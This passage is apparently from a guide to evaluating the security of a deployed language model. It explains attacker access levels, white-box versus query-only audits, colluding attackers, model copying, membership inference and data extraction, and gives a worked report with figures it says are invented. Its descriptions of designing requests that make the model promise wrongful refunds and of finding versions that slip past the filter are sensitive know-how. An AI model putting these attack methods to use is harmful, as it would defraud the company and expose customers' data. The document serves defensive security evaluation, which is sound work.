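One example is a defence that adds the same random numbers to every output. Suppose an attacker knows that the output for some input would be (2.0, 0.5) without the defence, and the service returns (2.3, 0.1). She subtracts the first from the second, gets (0.3, −0.4), and can subtract those numbers from every later reply. If the service draws new numbers for each request, she can't use the numbers from one reply to correct the next.

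| Secret | Easy to replace? | Safe from queries? | May the defence rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed, new for each request | Yes | Yes, if there are too many possible seeds to try | Yes |
| Random seed, fixed at launch | Yes | Often not, because its effects repeat | Only if tests show that it does not leak |
| Cryptographic key | Usually | Yes, if the scheme is sound and the service uses it correctly | Yes |
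| Base model's identity | No, because the company would have to fine-tune another model | No, because fingerprinting can reveal it | No |
| Defence's design | No, because the company would have to invent another | Often not, and staff or documents may reveal it | No |

A defence can fail even when its secret is good. An attacker may average out fresh random noise without learning the seed. A watermark with a good key may still fail because it depends on a second secret, such as the image generator, that an attacker can replace with a public model.

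The distinction between a secret and a design can be unclear. Blacklight's memory of 50 pictures is a setting that the provider could change in a minute, so it meets the first condition. But an attacker could open several accounts, leave a different gap between attempts on each, and see which accounts stay open. The evaluator should assume that she eventually learns the setting and should count the accounts she loses while learning it.

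The support company's fine-tuned weights don't meet the conditions either. They take time and money to replace, and replies can reveal something about them. The evaluator may still withhold them from the simulated attacker, because an outsider lacks them. She then has to state that the result no longer applies if the weights leak.

### Why the evaluator may have more access than the attacker

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list the tests that each kind of access makes possible.

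| What the evaluator has | Tests it adds |
|---|---|
| Queries | Standard test sets, attacks written by hand, attacks transferred from other models, and searches without gradients |
| Token probabilities | Searches guided by those probabilities |
| Weights and gradients | Gradient-based attacks, changes to the model's internal numbers, study of how it produces an answer, and further fine-tuning |
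| Code, training data and documents | Checks of the data and training method, and tests aimed at known weaknesses |

A search that uses only queries can easily miss a rare failure, such as an unusual request that makes the support company's model promise a refund it should refuse. An evaluator who has the weights can calculate which changes to a request make the wrong answer more likely, and may find a failure in far fewer attempts.

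Extra access also lets the evaluator test parts of the system separately. If no phone numbers appear in the replies, a customer can't tell whether the model never memorised any or the filter removed them. She can find out by turning the filter off. This matters to the company because a model that has memorised phone numbers will start to reveal them as soon as the filter fails.

A company may not want to give an outside evaluator its model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that lets the evaluator run any analysis on the model without being able to copy it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit, partly because the results match how the system behaves in practice. An evaluator can use both kinds of access, searching with the weights and then using a customer account to check what she finds.

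### What a white-box failure says about a query-only attacker

If the evaluator uses the weights to find a request that produces the wrong refund, she has shown that such a request exists. She should then send it from a customer account, with the normal settings and filter. If it works, any customer who had the request could use it, and one customer could pass it to thousands of others. She still does not know how many queries a customer would need to find it. To estimate that, she has to run both a query attack and an attack designed on the public base model, within the customer's budget.

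If the request fails from the customer account, the interface may have changed it, or the filter may have blocked the reply. The evaluator should then look for a version that gets through. Some white-box tests produce no request to try from that account. An evaluator who makes a model misbehave by changing its internal numbers or fine-tuning it again has found a possible weakness, but a customer can do neither, and there may be no text that has the same effect.

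A white-box test that finds no successful attack is also limited evidence of robustness, because the defence may only have made the gradients useless to the attacker. So the evaluator should run query attacks even when white-box attacks fail.

### Official labels and attackers who work together

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses the usual three labels for attacker knowledge in a chapter on models that make predictions. It calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. Its grey-box attackers include one who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who has data from the same distribution as the training data, but it gives no example of an attacker who has the base weights and lacks only the fine-tuned ones. Labelling the support company's customer "grey-box, as defined by NIST" would therefore be correct but would omit her biggest advantage, which is access to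 the base weights.

The labels also describe one attacker at a time. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of colluding attackers, considers people with different goals who share what they learn. Someone looking for an adversarial example may send thousands of queries and throw away every reply except the last. Another attacker could use those replies to train a surrogate, so the two have a reason to share the cost of the queries, or the first attacker could sell the replies to the other.

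The survey describes two ways one attack can help another. An attack on a deployed model can give the attacker something a later attack needs, such as a surrogate model that behaves like the target or a better idea of the training data. An attack during training can make a later attack more effective. For example, an attacker can add records that make the model memorise more, which helps with membership inference.

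Separate tests for each goal may therefore underestimate the danger to the support company. A rival who has copied the model could sell the copy to a fraudster, who would use it to design requests for false refunds. The evaluator can test this by letting each attack use the results of the earlier ones. She should also count each shared query only once, because a million replies bought to copy the model don't have to be bought again for the fraud.

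### A vague claim and a complete one

The table shows two ways to report the same evaluation of the support company's model. Every quotation, version number, date and figure in it is invented. Each percentage has a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

| Part | Vague version | Complete version |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Our support assistant" | Version 3.2 of the model and its filter, as offered to customers in September 2026 |
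| Access | "We tested it as a black box." | The attacker has 50 customer accounts. She can set the temperature, begin replies and edit earlier turns. She sees text and five log-probabilities per position, and cannot set a logit bias. |
| Public components | Not mentioned | She has the base weights, tokenizer, published adapters, sibling models and public support conversations. |
| What she knows and lacks | Not mentioned | She knows how the filter works. She lacks the fine-tuned weights and the support records. |
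| Budgets | "Thousands of queries" | One million calls for each goal over 20 days. She has 20,000 distinct questions for copying and 5,000 candidate complaints for membership inference, each sent as about 200 openings. Local work took 300 hours on one graphics processor. |
| Tests | "Industry-standard attacks" | Query attacks with and without log-probabilities, attacks designed on the base model, distillation with cleaned replies, membership inference with and without the base model, and extraction of planted records |
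| Wrong answers | "Highly robust" | The attacks changed 92 of 400 correct answers to wrong ones (23%, interval 19% to 27%). With the fine-tuned weights, they changed 244 (61%, 56% to 66%), and all 244 requests also worked from a customer account. |
| Copying | "Our technology is protected." | The copy answered 710 of 1,000 new questions correctly (71%, 68% to 74%). A copy made without queries answered 620 (62%, 59% to 65%). Accuracy was still rising at one million calls. |
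| Membership | "Customer data is safe." | At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best attack identified 300 of 2,500 training complaints (12%, 11% to 13%). |
| Extraction | "No data leaks" | The attacks recovered none of 100 planted phone numbers (upper limit 3%). With the filter off, they recovered 6 (6%, 3% to 12%). |
| Combined attack | Not mentioned | With the copied model and a total of two million calls, the attacks changed 140 of the 400 correct answers (35%, 30% to 40%). |
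| Validity | "We take security seriously." | The result expires after six months, or earlier if a listed event occurs. |

Someone could read the vague version as a promise of complete security, and no experiment could contradict that version. The complete version reports a fairly weak model, but a buyer can tell from it what to worry about. An attacker who wants a wrong refund answer has a realistic chance of getting one, while phone numbers seem to be protected mainly by the filter.

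The upper limit of 3% for extraction comes from asking how high the true rate, p, could be if the attack failed on all 100 planted numbers. If each number had the same independent chance p of being recovered, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

With 1,000 planted numbers and no successes, the limit would fall to about 0.3%. A result of no successes therefore means little unless the evaluator says how many chances the attack had.

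These intervals cover only the chance variation in which requests and records the evaluator tested. They don't show how much the results would change if the company retrained the model, or how much better a cleverer attack would do. The success rates are best read as a lower bound on what this attacker can do.

### Events that require another test

Grosse and colleagues describe their survey as a snapshot of practice, which researchers should keep monitoring. A test result also describes one point in time, so the evaluator should list the changes that would make it out of date.

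| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The company changes the base model or fine-tunes again | All the tests |
| The interface accepts or returns something new, such as a logit bias | The interface check, the last-layer test and every attack that could use the change |
| The company changes the filter | The extraction test and the attacks that produce wrong answers |
| The price, daily allowance or checks on new accounts change | The budget calculation, then the tests whose success was still rising |
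| Someone publishes a more closely related model or a better attack | The tests for the goals it could affect |
| The fine-tuned weights leak | All the privacy tests with full access, while the white-box figure for wrong answers becomes the main one |
| Some of the support records leak | The privacy tests, with the leaked records added to the attacker's data |
| Six months pass without any of these | The interface check and the list of public components, followed by any tests they affect |

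The company will know when it changes its own filter, but it could easily miss a new model on a public website. The claim should therefore name someone who checks every month for new models, attacks and leaks, and who can withdraw the result.
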